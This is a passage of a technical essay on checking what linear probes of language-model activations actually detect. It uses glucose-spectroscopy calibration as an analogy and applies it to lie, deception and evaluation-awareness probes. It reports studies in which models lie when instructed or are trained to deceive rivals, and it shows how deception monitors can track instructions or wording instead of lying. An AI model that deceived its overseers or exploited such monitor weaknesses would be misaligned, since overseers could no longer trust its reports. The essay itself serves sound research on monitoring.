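One remedy is to train a second probe on features of the text alone and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. In simulations without contamination, this method's false-alarm rate was 3% with 96 text features, the same number as the simulated activations had, and 99% with 1,200. With more features, the text probe had to estimate more weights from the same data, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%, and the resulting gap between the two probes looked like contamination. Shuffling the labels could not reveal this problem, because both probes then score about 50%.

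Braun therefore looked at how accuracy changes from layer to layer instead of how high it is. To correct for changes that come from wording, Braun split the reference questions into two halves that differ in wording, trained probes to separate them, and subtracted those probes' accuracy at each layer. In one set of simulations, where differences in wording became 50% easier to read with depth, this correction reduced the false-alarm rate from 72% to 5%.

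The correction was less successful on real models. It depends on a random division of the reference questions, but the permutation test had treated the correction as a known constant. When Braun repeated the division with different random seeds in four tests on deliberately contaminated models, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores. This did not show up in the simulations because they divided the reference questions by the feature that caused the differences in wording. With real text, nobody knows that feature exactly, and a poor substitute makes the division almost arbitrary.

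To account for this, Braun added random noise with the correction's variance to every shuffled score. Variances add, so this makes the null distribution between $\sqrt{1+1.30^2}$ and $\sqrt{1+1.56^2}$ times as wide, or about 1.6 to 1.9 times. The p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and Braun reports no evidence of contamination in any of the tests. If the lie-probe team subtracts the score of a model that uses only sentence length, it should likewise refit that model for each shuffle and include any remaining random variation in the null distribution.

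### Which null fits which claim

| Null | What stays the same | What changes | What a better real score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled by conversation | Activations, number of labels of each kind, one label per conversation | The link between labels and activations | The activations predict the labels better than chance |
| Labels swapped within matched pairs | Activations, one label of each kind per pair | Which version of a scenario has which label | The activations differ between the two versions in a consistent way |
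| Random numbers in place of the inputs | Labels, table size, selection procedure | All content of the inputs and their correlations | The procedure finds more than it would in independent noise |
| Control task | Activations, one label per word type, words on both sides of the split | The link between words and their real labels | The probe does better than by memorising words (no $p$-value) |
| Network with all weights random | Texts, labels, architecture | Everything the network learned | Training made the property easier for a linear probe to read |
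| Random layers on trained word vectors | Texts, labels, word vectors | What the layers learned | The trained layers add to what the word vectors provide |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | The role of each neuron | Particular neurons matter (for sparse probes only) |

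## Finding out whether the probe reads the concept or a correlate

Near-infrared light penetrates a little way into skin, so a calibration model might in principle measure blood sugar without a needle. By 1998, researchers had published models that appeared to do so. Arnold, Burmeister and Small challenged these results in *Phantom Glucose Calibration Models from Simulated Noninvasive Human Near-Infrared Spectra* (1998), using samples that imitated human tissue but contained no glucose. They assigned a made-up glucose value to each successive spectrum and fitted PLS models to those values.

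The models failed, as they should, when the assigned values were in random order, but seemed to work when the values followed a time course. Their prediction errors were then essentially the same as in the published reports. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to some uncontrolled condition that changed over time along with the assigned values. A slowly warming instrument might be enough. Such a condition is a confounder. It varies with the target in the data, so a model can read it instead of the target.

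### Random labels and shifted labels

In an invented example, a researcher records one spectrum a minute from an animal's skin for seven hours, 420 in all, while its blood glucose slowly rises and falls. She splits the spectra at random into training and test data and compares three sets of labels. The errors are in millimoles of glucose per litre (mM):

| Labels | Prediction error |
|---|---:|
| Correct glucose values | 2 mM |
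| Correct values shifted by two hours | 3 mM |
| Values in random order | 12 mM |

An ordinary permutation test compares the first row with the last, and the model passes easily. But labels that are wrong by two hours do almost as well as the correct ones, closing 90% of the gap between random and correct labels.

To see why, suppose the spectra contain no glucose signal at all, only a few slow disturbances $u_1(t),\dots,u_k(t)$, such as changes in temperature. A linear model can then predict any label that is roughly a weighted sum of them,

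$$y(t)\approx a_1u_1(t)+\dots+a_ku_k(t).$$

A curve is easy to approximate this way if it rises and falls once or twice in seven hours, but not if it has been shuffled and jumps every minute. The permutation test therefore shows only that labels and spectra are related, and here time alone can relate them. The shifted curve no longer matches the glucose in the animal, but it is as smooth as the real curve, so drift can approximate it about equally well. It is a *structured wrong label*, meaning a label that is wrong about the target but keeps the pattern that a confounder could fit.

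Drift may not explain all of the shifted model's success, since a slow curve may still resemble itself two hours later. The random split also makes all the smooth labels easier to predict, but even holding out a block of time would not remove a drift that follows glucose all day.

### The net analyte signal

In the example, the error is lower with the correct labels than with the shifted ones, which suggests that the model's predictions depend partly on glucose. But a drift that happened to match the correct labels better than the shifted ones could produce the same difference. Chemists can check further because they can measure the spectrum of glucose in a glass cell, without the animal.

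Write each spectrum as

$$x = c\,s+Pa+e,$$

where $c$ is the glucose concentration and $s$ the spectrum of one unit of pure glucose. The columns of $P$ are orthogonal directions of length 1 that describe everything else that varies, such as water, fat and the baseline, $a$ holds their amounts, and $e$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ at every wavelength. A chemist wants a vector $b$ for which $b^\top x$ equals $c$ apart from noise, whatever $a$ is. This requires $b^\top s=1$ and $P^\top b=0$. The noise adds an error with variance $\sigma^2\lVert b\rVert^2$, so the best $b$ is the shortest one that meets both conditions.

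Now remove from $s$ its projection on the baseline directions:

$$s^*=(I-PP^\top)s.$$

Since $b$ is orthogonal to $P$, $b^\top s$ equals $b^\top s^*$. The shortest vector with $b^\top s^*=1$ points along $s^*$, so

$$b=\frac{s^*}{\lVert s^*\rVert^2}.$$

The vector $s^*$ is the net analyte signal, the part of the glucose spectrum that nothing else in the samples can produce. The ratio $\lVert s^*\rVert/\lVert s\rVert$ is the selectivity, which *PARAFAC-Assisted Excitation–Emission Matrix Fluorescence for Minimal-Preparation Co-Determination of Norfloxacin and Metoclopramide* defines as the fraction of the signal still usable after accounting for overlap.

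In an invented example with three wavelengths, the pure spectrum is (1, 2, 1), and the baseline moves up and down equally at all three. The spectrum's projection onto the baseline is (4/3, 4/3, 4/3), which leaves a net analyte signal of (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) and a best vector of (−0.5, 1, −0.5). The outer wavelengths get negative weights, even though glucose absorbs there, because those weights cancel the baseline. The selectivity is 1/3, so two-thirds of the signal is lost to overlap. If the baseline rose with the labels, a model could instead learn equal weights at all three wavelengths. That vector is orthogonal to the net analyte signal but only about 19 degrees from the pure spectrum. The right comparison for a fitted vector is therefore the net analyte signal $s^*$, not the pure spectrum $s$.

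Drift can lower a model's prediction error, but it is unlikely to make the fitted vector resemble $s^*$. Chemists use a version of this comparison. *Accurate Post-Calibration Predictions for Noninvasive Glucose Measurements in People* describes 160 PLS models, each fitted to one person's Raman spectra, which measure light scattered by the skin. The researchers argue that the consistency of the regression vectors across people shows that the correlation with glucose is not spurious. They also compare the average vector with the spectrum of a glucose solution. This comparison is the better argument, because a shared drift could also make the vectors consistent if everyone went through the same protocol.

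The check depends on how completely $P$ describes the baseline. Heise, Delbeck and Marbach (2021), in *Noninvasive Monitoring of Glucose Using Near-Infrared Reflection Spectroscopy of Skin*, consider the net analyte signal a useful approximation only when measurements are stable and enough signal remains after the projection. Instead of fitting to reference values, they compute the vector from the glucose spectrum and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of spectra in which glucose hardly changes:

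$$b=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}s}{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}.$$

If $\Sigma$ consists of noise plus disturbances with variances $\lambda_j$ along the columns $p_j$ of $P$, then

$$\Sigma^{-1}s\;\propto\; s-\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\sigma^2}\,p_jp_j^\top s.$$

For large disturbances, the fraction is close to 1 and the result is the net analyte signal. For small disturbances, the formula keeps more of the glucose signal but also lets in a little interference.

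Heise and colleagues also faced a confounder that shuffling or shifting the labels would not expose. Dissolved glucose displaces water, so the water signal falls whenever glucose rises, and earlier statistical calibrations had used this drop as a signal of glucose. They added artificial variation in water to $\Sigma$, which makes the vector insensitive to water. On 133 spectra from the lip of one person with diabetes, the predictions roughly followed blood glucose over two days but were far less accurate than a usable device requires.

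### A pure spectrum for a concept

Nobody can put lying in a glass cell. When chemists lack the pure spectrum, which is the usual case, they often derive a net analyte signal from the fitted model. *Smart Online Coffee Roasting Process Control* gives the formula

$$x^*=b(b^\top b)^{-1}b^\top x.$$

This is the projection of a spectrum on $b$, so it always points along $b$. It can be used to calculate a model's sensitivity but not to check what the model measures, because it would point along $b$ even if the model were measuring drift.

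A team needs a direction from somewhere other than the probe's training data. The obvious candidate is the difference in activations between two texts that differ only in the concept. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested two such probes, each made from the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" after a single question. The probes had to separate a model's truthful answers from false ones it gave while playing a character such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe made from "Are you a helpful AI?" had an AUROC of 0.549, and the one made from "Are you being deceptive?" had an AUROC of 0.196.

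An AUROC of 0.196 means that the direction carries information but has the wrong sign. The second probe's inventors had already reversed its sign because that worked better in their experiments. When von Klinski and colleagues placed the true and false answers after the same prompt, its AUROC rose to 0.655, so neither sign would have worked in both settings. A chemist knows the sign in advance, because more glucose means more absorption by glucose.

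The direction may also change with context. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied models in a game where they were supposed to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it perfectly. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, the AUROC of the same direction fell as low as 0.282, although newly trained probes reached 1. Pure spectra are an idealisation in chemistry too, because every sample alters the analyte's spectrum in its own way (Kalivas and Spiers, *Perspective on Chemometric Data Analysis Processes*). In many samples these changes are small enough to ignore, but we have no comparable assurance about changes in a concept's direction.

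The other half of the calculation, estimating the baseline, transfers better. Chemists can estimate it from people whose glucose is steady, and the lie-probe team can estimate it from conversations without lies, which are easy to generate. These should include conversations with odd but harmless instructions. Otherwise $P$ will not include the effect of receiving an unusual instruction, and the projection will leave that effect in the supposed lie signal.

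### Probes that followed the data source or the wording

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to distinguish three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B. They used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the hypothesis that best explains some observations). At layer 32 of 40, the probes reached 100% cross-validated accuracy, and a permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave $p<0.0002$.

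However, the examples labelled "deductive" in these data are exactly the ones from LogiQA. The benchmarks differ in topic and vocabulary, and αNLI has two answer options while the others have four. A probe that detects any of these differences would also pass the shuffle test, just as a glucose model can pass it by tracking time instead of glucose.

Sahoo and colleagues tested what the probe used by predicting the activations from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the length of the response, then subtracting the predictions. The probe's accuracy on the remainder was about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation, but this doesn't follow, because predicting activations from the benchmark's name amounts to predicting each class's average. Subtracting the predictions therefore gives all three classes nearly the same average, which leaves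 a linear probe almost nothing to find even if the model represents the types of reasoning perfectly. They partly acknowledge this and suggest removing only option count and length in future work, though that might still leave differences in topic.

Their other evidence is also weak. Adding the direction between two types to the activations corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions, but they tested this on at most 15 questions. The experiment shows that 100% accuracy is no evidence for separate types of reasoning when each type has its own benchmark, but it doesn't show what the probe reads.

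Removing a suspected cue from the text is a more direct test. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing highly predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes that detect malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probes therefore depended on those words. However, harmless requests now scored higher than malicious ones at least 90% of the time, so the edited texts still differed in some way that the probes could pick up.

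### An instruction that predicts the label

The lie probe has the same problem as the reasoning probe. The instruction to lie is visible text that affects the activations for every later sentence, so a probe could score 100% by detecting the instruction.

Jayabahu gives a formula for how often "told to lie" and "lied" agree. Suppose half the answers follow an honest instruction and half follow an instruction that calls for a lie. If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the other, the two labels agree at the rate

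$$\gamma=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-d_h)+d_d\bigr].$$

In the secret-bit game, Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time under one wording, so $\gamma$ was 1 and no score on such data could favour one reading over the other. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 12% of cases under the honest instruction and 69% under the deceptive one, so $\gamma$ was 0.785. In the lie-probe team's data, a quarter of the instructed sentences are true and there are no lies elsewhere, so the two labels differ for only 150 of the 1,200 sentences and $\gamma$ is 0.875. The team needs to label those 150 sentences individually to learn anything from them.

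According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the choice of system prompt used in training (the opening text that tells a model how to behave) explains 70.6% of the variation in deception probes' performance, while the choice of factual training data explains 2.5%. The researchers infer that the probes capture an intent to deceive. But the numbers would be the same if the probes captured the prompt's wording, since changing the prompt changes both the intent and the wording.

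Jayabahu tried to separate the instruction from the lie by inserting answers that stated no value for the secret bit, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 when whole episodes and wordings were held out of training. Probes can therefore detect the instruction even when there is no lie. The experiment doesn't rule out that they read an intent to deceive, which the model could have had even though the inserted answers gave it no chance to act on it.

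### Varying the confounder by design

The most reliable remedy is to collect data in which the concept and the confounder vary independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this for probes that detect whether a language model is being tested. Such probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, so a probe can separate the two by format alone. Devbunova added the two missing combinations: user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts from a test dataset. The table shows the share of prompts that probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests.

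| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual two groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's predictions followed the format almost completely. Whether the other probe succeeded is less certain, because each group had only one kind of source and the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. Another language model had rewritten all the user requests in benchmark format, but none of the real benchmark questions, so the probe may have learned to detect rewriting. With two or more sources per group, Devbunova could have held out one from each group.

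Jayabahu's game shows the benefit in a cleaner setting. With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the task calls for are the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could learn either one. Jayabahu had used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it always deceived rivals. At the model's final layer, the ally-only probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score was not evidence that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe also had twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes with equal numbers, but more ally trials alone could not have separated the two labels.

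The lie-probe team could divide its 60 conversations equally among the four combinations of instruction (present or absent) and answer (false or true). A probe that reads only the instruction would then classify the answers as true or false with 50% accuracy. Instructed lies and uninstructed truths are easy to obtain. For the other two groups, the team may have to write answers into the model's turn, as von Klinski and colleagues did. But a false answer written by the team is not necessarily a lie by the model, so the team should also look for situations where the model lies without being instructed to.

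### Matching and balancing

A team that can't vary a confounder freely can at least match it across the two classes. Devbunova's benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user requests. She sorted the questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of user requests for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of similar length in each class. *The Illusion of Intent* proposes using harmless and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary.

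von Klinski and colleagues matched the prompt itself. In their original data, truthful answers followed a standard assistant prompt and false answers followed a prompt to play a character, so the prompt alone gave away the label. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt |
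|---|---:|---:|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive instructions | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false facts after the same request | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |

The probes that learned from opposing instructions fell below chance, while the other two hardly changed. One exception is a probe that had nearly the same training data as the one in the first row but a different fitting method. It fell only from 0.921 to 0.824.

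The shared prompt is not neutral, because the truthful answer now disobeys it and is also less likely. A probe that reads obedience would therefore rank the false answer above the truthful one. In a separate test, von Klinski and colleagues asked for simple sums in a given format, and only the wrong answer followed it. Every earlier probe scored below chance except the one with the reversed sign.

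They then trained a new probe on data that included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, labelling both answers by whether they were true. It scored 0.976 with the shared prompt. It also scored 1.000 on three tests for particular confounders, which is less impressive because they had designed its training data against those confounders. Matching only deals with confounders that somebody has thought of, so passing such tests does not guarantee much. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with the shared prompt.

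For the lie probe, the team could run each scenario twice, once with the instruction to lie and once with an equally long and odd instruction, such as to answer like a sea captain. This balances topic as well as length and oddness, but not words such as "lie" and "false", so some honest conversations should contain these too, for example in a discussion of a court case. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that some well-known deception probes partly respond to text that is merely about deception.

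### Structured wrong labels

When a team can't balance existing data, it can test how well the same procedure predicts an irrelevant distinction with the same structure. For the reasoning probe, this could be the difference between two benchmarks that both test deduction. If a probe separates those with 100% accuracy, 100% accuracy on deduction versus induction is weak evidence that it reads the type of reasoning. Zolfaghari's models fine-tuned on random data served the same purpose, and a probe could also tell them apart almost perfectly.

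The lie-probe team could collect 30 conversations with the sea-captain instruction and 30 with no special instruction, and train a probe to separate them. If that probe scores as well as the lie probe, the lie probe's score may show only that instructions change the activations. If the conversations took place over several weeks, the team should also train a probe to separate those before an arbitrary date from those after it.

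These wrong labels rarely give a useful $p$-value because too few of them are independent. For example, shifting a seven-hour glucose curve by another minute produces almost the same curve. The important result is how much the real label's score differs from the wrong labels' scores. A wrong label can also be easier to predict than the real one, in which case its high score does not show that the real probe relied on the same cue.

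### Text-only baselines

A team can also train a classifier on the text alone and see how close its performance comes to the probe's. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) turns each prompt into word counts, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and fits a logistic regression on the same folds as the probe. It also tries a character-based classifier and uses the best text classifier as the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds features such as question length and the number of digits, and counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both the text classifier and always guessing the most common class.

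*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports that a probe for the cognitive difficulty of questions reached 90% accuracy. Text classifiers scored above chance but well below the probe, so simple differences in wording do not fully explain the probe's accuracy.

But a word counter is a weak baseline. Beating it shows that the probe uses something more complex than individual words, which could still be a confounder. For a fixed network, the text determines the activations, so a good enough text classifier could always match the probe, if only by running the same network. The clearest exception comes from comparing different networks on the same text. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had two models deny the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and a non-linear probe separated the denials with an AUROC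 of 0.995.

For the lie-probe data, the text baseline should receive the whole conversation, including the instruction, because the activations contain information from all of it. A word counter would then probably score 100%, which no probe could beat. Giving the baseline only the answer would make the probe look better, but the comparison would be unfair. The team has to change the data before a text baseline can be informative.

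### Predicting the confounder from the probe's score

The last remedy requires no new probe. The team takes the finished probe's score for each sentence and checks whether it predicts the confounder. It should do this separately for true sentences and lies, because even a perfect lie detector will partly predict the instruction when the two are correlated. With the team's data, and ties counted as half, two ideal probes would have these AUROCs:

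| Comparison | Probe that reads only the instruction | Probe that reads only lying |
|---|---:|---:|
| All instructed sentences against all others | 1.0 | 0.875 |
| Instructed lies against instructed truths | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Instructed truths against uninstructed truths | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The first row is the team's original test, where the probe that reads only the instruction does better. The other two rows clearly separate the ideal probes, and a real probe may fall between those ideals.

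The 12 held-out conversations contain 90 instructed lies and 30 instructed truths. Jayabahu suggests a rough minimum of 25 examples in the smaller group, so the second comparison is just feasible. The team should compare lies and truths within each conversation, which keeps the topic the same. The third comparison is between conversations, with only six in each group, so it will be much less precise.

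Even a good result in the second row wouldn't separate lying from obedience, because a model that lies under this instruction is also obeying it. Jayabahu tested probes trained on opposing instructions in this situation, holding out one wording of the instructions at a time. Only two of the five wordings left enough obedient and disobedient answers for a test, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. To tell whether the probe reads lying or obedience, the team would need lies that break an instruction.

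### When a correlate is good enough

For someone who only wants a working monitor, it often doesn't matter what the probe reads, as long as its alarms are right. Because glucose displaces water, a glucose calibration that partly reads water can work well on laboratory solutions, where little else changes the amount of water. Likewise, if a company wants to know when users instruct its model to lie, a probe that detects the instruction is enough.

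The argument depends on the correlation holding in use, and a random split of the training data can't test that. Knowing what causes the correlation is a better way to judge whether it will hold. Glucose physically displaces water, but skin also gains and loses water for unrelated reasons. Glucose correlates with the time since the experiment began only because the experiment followed a schedule, which a patient at home won't follow.

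Lying and instructions to lie are similarly correlated because of how researchers collect data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an overall AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. More than 90% of the deceptive test answers followed an instruction to deceive. When paired truthful and deceptive answers were compared, the AUROC was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 when the model deceived without being told to. The overall score therefore overstates how well the detector would work as a monitor for uninstructed lies.

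## What the weights and the selected variables show

Once the lie-probe team trusts its probe's score, it will probably want to know which neurons the probe relies on. A neuron with a larger weight changes the score more, but the weights don't reliably show which neurons carry information about lying. A neuron that carries none can get a large weight, and one that carries a lot can get a weight of zero.

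### Weights and patterns

Suppose two channels record a signal $s$ and a disturbance $n$, which are independent and both have variance 1:

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n.$$

The best weights are (1, −1), because $x_1-x_2$ is exactly $s$. The second channel contains no signal, yet it gets as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the disturbance.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this case to warn against reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain. The disturbance could be a heartbeat that both electrodes pick up, and a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place. Their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the channels:

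$$\Sigma w=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

They call the result a pattern. It shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel, and here it correctly gives the second channel a zero. In general, if $\hat s=w^\top x$ is the probe's score, the pattern is

$$a=\frac{\Sigma w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,\hat s)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat s)},$$

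so each entry is the slope from regressing one channel on the score.

The opposite error is also possible, because a channel that contains the signal can get a weight of zero. If $x_1=s$ and $x_2=s+n$, the best weights are (1, 0), because the first channel already provides the signal and the second would only add noise. The pattern is (1, 1), since both channels contain the signal.

A channel with no signal can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in their average on the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated, and the best weights are 1 for the first channel and 2 for the second. The correlation with the class is 0.04 for the second channel alone, 0.83 for the first alone, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

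The signs of the weights can mislead too. In the three-wavelength glucose example, the outer wavelengths had negative weights although glucose absorbs there. Multiplying the weight vector by the covariance matrix recovers the pure glucose spectrum, apart from a small noise term, if the baseline varies independently of glucose.

In partly simulated recordings from the surface of the brain, however, channels without signal seldom got a large weight. Weights and patterns point in the same direction if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. But the lie probe's neurons are collinear, so its team should compute the pattern.

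Computing the pattern takes one covariance per neuron, between the neuron's activations and the probe's score. The pattern is also much better determined than the weights. Many different sets of weights give the same scores on the training sentences, and they all give the same pattern there, because the pattern depends on the weights only through the score.

However, a flawed model produces a misleading pattern. If the lie probe's score follows the instruction rather than lying itself, its pattern will show the neurons that respond to the instruction.

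### How chemists read a regression vector

Chemists know this problem from PLS, whose coefficients over the wavelengths look like a spectrum, so people are tempted to read them as one. *Interpretation of regression coefficients under a latent variable regression model* explains why this is risky. The model assumes that the absorbances and the outcome both depend on a few shared underlying variables, not that the absorbances act on the outcome directly. A single coefficient therefore doesn't describe what would happen if one absorbance rose while its neighbours stayed the same, which hardly ever happens in a real sample.

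One tool for reading such models is target projection, which condenses a PLS model with several components into a single one. Baumeister, Aadland and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate pattern analysis*, describe the steps, here for a mean-centred table $X$:

1. Fit a PLS model, choose the number of components by repeated resampling, and take its regression vector $b$.
2. Scale it to length 1: $w=b/\lVert b\rVert$.
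3. Compute the score $t=Xw$, which is proportional to the model's predictions.
4. Compute the loading $p=X^\top t/t^\top t$.
5. Split the data into the part that goes with the predictions, $tp^\top$, and a remainder $E=X-tp^\top$.

The loading in step 4 is the same quantity as the pattern of Haufe and colleagues. The selectivity ratio compares the two parts from step 5 for each variable. Since the data are centred, it depends only on the correlation $r_j$ between variable $j$ and the score:

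$$\mathrm{SR}_j=\frac{\lVert t\,p_j\rVert^2}{\lVert e_j\rVert^2}=\frac{r_j^2}{1-r_j^2}.$$

In the first two-channel example, $r^2$ is 1/2 for the first channel and 0 for the second, so the ratios are 1 and 0. Baumeister and colleagues prefer to divide by the variable's total variance instead of the remainder. This gives $r_j^2$, which can't exceed 1 and is easier to compare between variables.

*Variable importance* (2020) compares the selectivity ratio with a similar index that uses the regression vector directly in place of the loading. On data from liquid chromatography, infrared spectroscopy and NMR, the selectivity ratio was better for interpretation and for choosing biomarkers. According to the paper, the other index did worse because the regression vector mixes variation related to the outcome with variation unrelated to it. *Variable importance in latent variable regression models*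 (Kvalheim, Arneberg and colleagues, 2014) had earlier proposed graphs that show how much of each kind of variation a variable contains.

These tools do not protect against overfitting. *Review of Variable Selection Methods for Discriminant-Type Problems in Chemometrics* warns that selectivity ratios and VIP scores can reflect overfitting in the PLS-DA model used to compute them. If a model has memorised its training labels, its training scores almost equal those labels, so any variable that correlates with the labels by chance gets a high selectivity ratio. The lie-probe team can avoid this by computing the pattern on held-out sentences.

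A pattern may also reflect known covariates. Baumeister and colleagues first subtract the part of the outcome and of every variable that age and sex can predict, then compute the pattern from the remainders. The lie-probe team could do the same with sentence length. It should not do so with the instruction, because that would also remove most of any real lie signal.

### Why two good probes can point in different directions

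Many researchers don't fit a probe by logistic regression. They take the average activations of the two classes and use the difference, $d=\mu_+-\mu_-$, as the direction. This difference-of-means probe is already a pattern, because it records how each neuron changes between the classes. Logistic regression instead estimates weights. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, these weights are proportional to

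$$\Sigma_c^{-1}d,$$

given enough data. The inverse covariance matrix gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary for other reasons. In the example where the best weights were (1, 2), the difference of means is proportional to (1, 0), so the two probes are 63 degrees apart. A large angle between them is therefore no evidence that they detect different concepts.

A weight penalty moves one solution towards the other. For the first two-channel example, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ gives weights proportional to

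$$(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\;\propto\;\begin{pmatrix}1+\lambda\\-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Without a penalty, the two channels have equally large weights. With $\lambda=9$, the first channel's weight is ten times as large as the second's. So the penalty strength, which the team chose for accuracy, also affects which neurons look important. The number of PLS components has a similar effect. With two classes, the first component's weights are proportional to the difference between the class means, and later components add variables that cancel disturbances.

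The fitting method can also affect what a probe detects. In the comparison by von Klinski and colleagues, two lie detectors had nearly the same training data, but only one fell below chance when true and false answers shared a prompt.

### Selected sets are seldom unique

If many neurons carry similar information, many short lists of neurons will predict about equally well, so a selected list can be harder to interpret than it looks, even though it looks easier than 4,096 weights.

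Kuligowski, Pérez Guaita and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the effect of chance correlations on variable selection*, applied two selection methods to spectra from a Gaucher disease study with 40 samples and 590 variables. One method kept 52 variables and the other kept 47. Only 11 variables were in both sets, including the 10 that earlier work had found.

Two random sets of these sizes would share about four variables, so the methods agreed more than expected by chance. But almost all of the agreement came from the 10 known variables. Among the other 580, one method selected 42 and the other 37, and they shared only one, compared with about 2.7 expected from random selection.

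The remaining variables may still be informative. Neighbouring or related peaks can carry the same information, so one method may select a peak and the other its neighbour. Still, a researcher who had used only one method could not have told from its list which 10 variables the other would also select.

Resampling can show how much a list of selected variables depends on the particular samples. *Developing A Baseline Metabolomic Signature Associated with COVID-19 Severity* describes a PLS-DA model that the researchers refitted on 100 splits of their data. The model selected 479 substances in at least one split. Only 115 appeared in at least 80 splits and had an average VIP score above 1, though the ten with the highest scores appeared in all 100. The researchers then built a smaller model from five substances whose correlations with each other were below 0.3. Such a set is convenient for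 a blood test, but by design it leaves out informative substances that correlate with one already chosen.

*Classification of Parkinson’s disease and isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder*, which analyses substances in skin oil, uses a similar rule. It counts a substance as important if its VIP score exceeds 1 and the model selects it in more than 80% of the rounds of repeated threefold cross-validation.

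Such a threshold is weaker evidence than it looks because the rounds reuse the same samples. In threefold cross-validation, each model trains on two-thirds of the data, and two such training sets from different repetitions share about two-thirds of their samples. A noise variable that correlates with the labels by chance in the full data set will therefore also correlate with them in most rounds. Researchers can repeat the resampling with shuffled labels to see how stable noise can look.

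The threshold can also reject informative variables. If two neurons are near-copies and a sparse probe picks one of them at random in each round, each will appear in about half of the rounds. Both then fail the 80% rule, although the probe always uses one of them. Chemists can avoid this by counting how often a model selects any wavelength in a band, rather than counting each wavelength separately. Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so a probing team would first have to group them by correlation.

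As a stricter check, the lie-probe team could divide its 48 training conversations into two halves of 24, rank the neurons separately in each, and compare the top 40. The halves have no conversations in common, so chance differences in one don't carry over to the other. Two random lists of 40 would share 0.4 neurons on average. If the team ranks neurons by their raw difference in means, it still needs a comparison with shuffled labels, because neurons with unusually variable activations tend to show large differences under any labelling. They could rank high in both halves without having anything to do with lying.

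### Ranking neurons

In 2022, Antverg and Belinkov criticised the usual way of finding the neurons that matter for a linguistic property. Researchers used a probe to rank the neurons and then tested the ranking with the same probe, so a good result could come from either a good ranking or a good probe. They also pointed out that the neurons that encode a property need not be the ones the model uses.

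The two-channel examples also suggest that the best ranking of neurons depends on its purpose. Someone building a monitor from few neurons should keep one that cancels a disturbance, even if it carries no information about lying. In the example with weights (1, 2), dropping the second channel would lower the correlation with the class from 0.92 to 0.83. But to find where the information is, one should rank by the pattern, which gives that channel zero. A test that retrains the probe on the top-ranked neurons favours rankings suited to monitoring, so it can't validate a claim about where the model represents lying.

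Leask and Al Moubayed describe a probe by examples instead of neurons. The weights of any probe with a penalty on squared weights are a weighted sum of its training activations,

$$w=\sum_i \alpha_i h_i,$$

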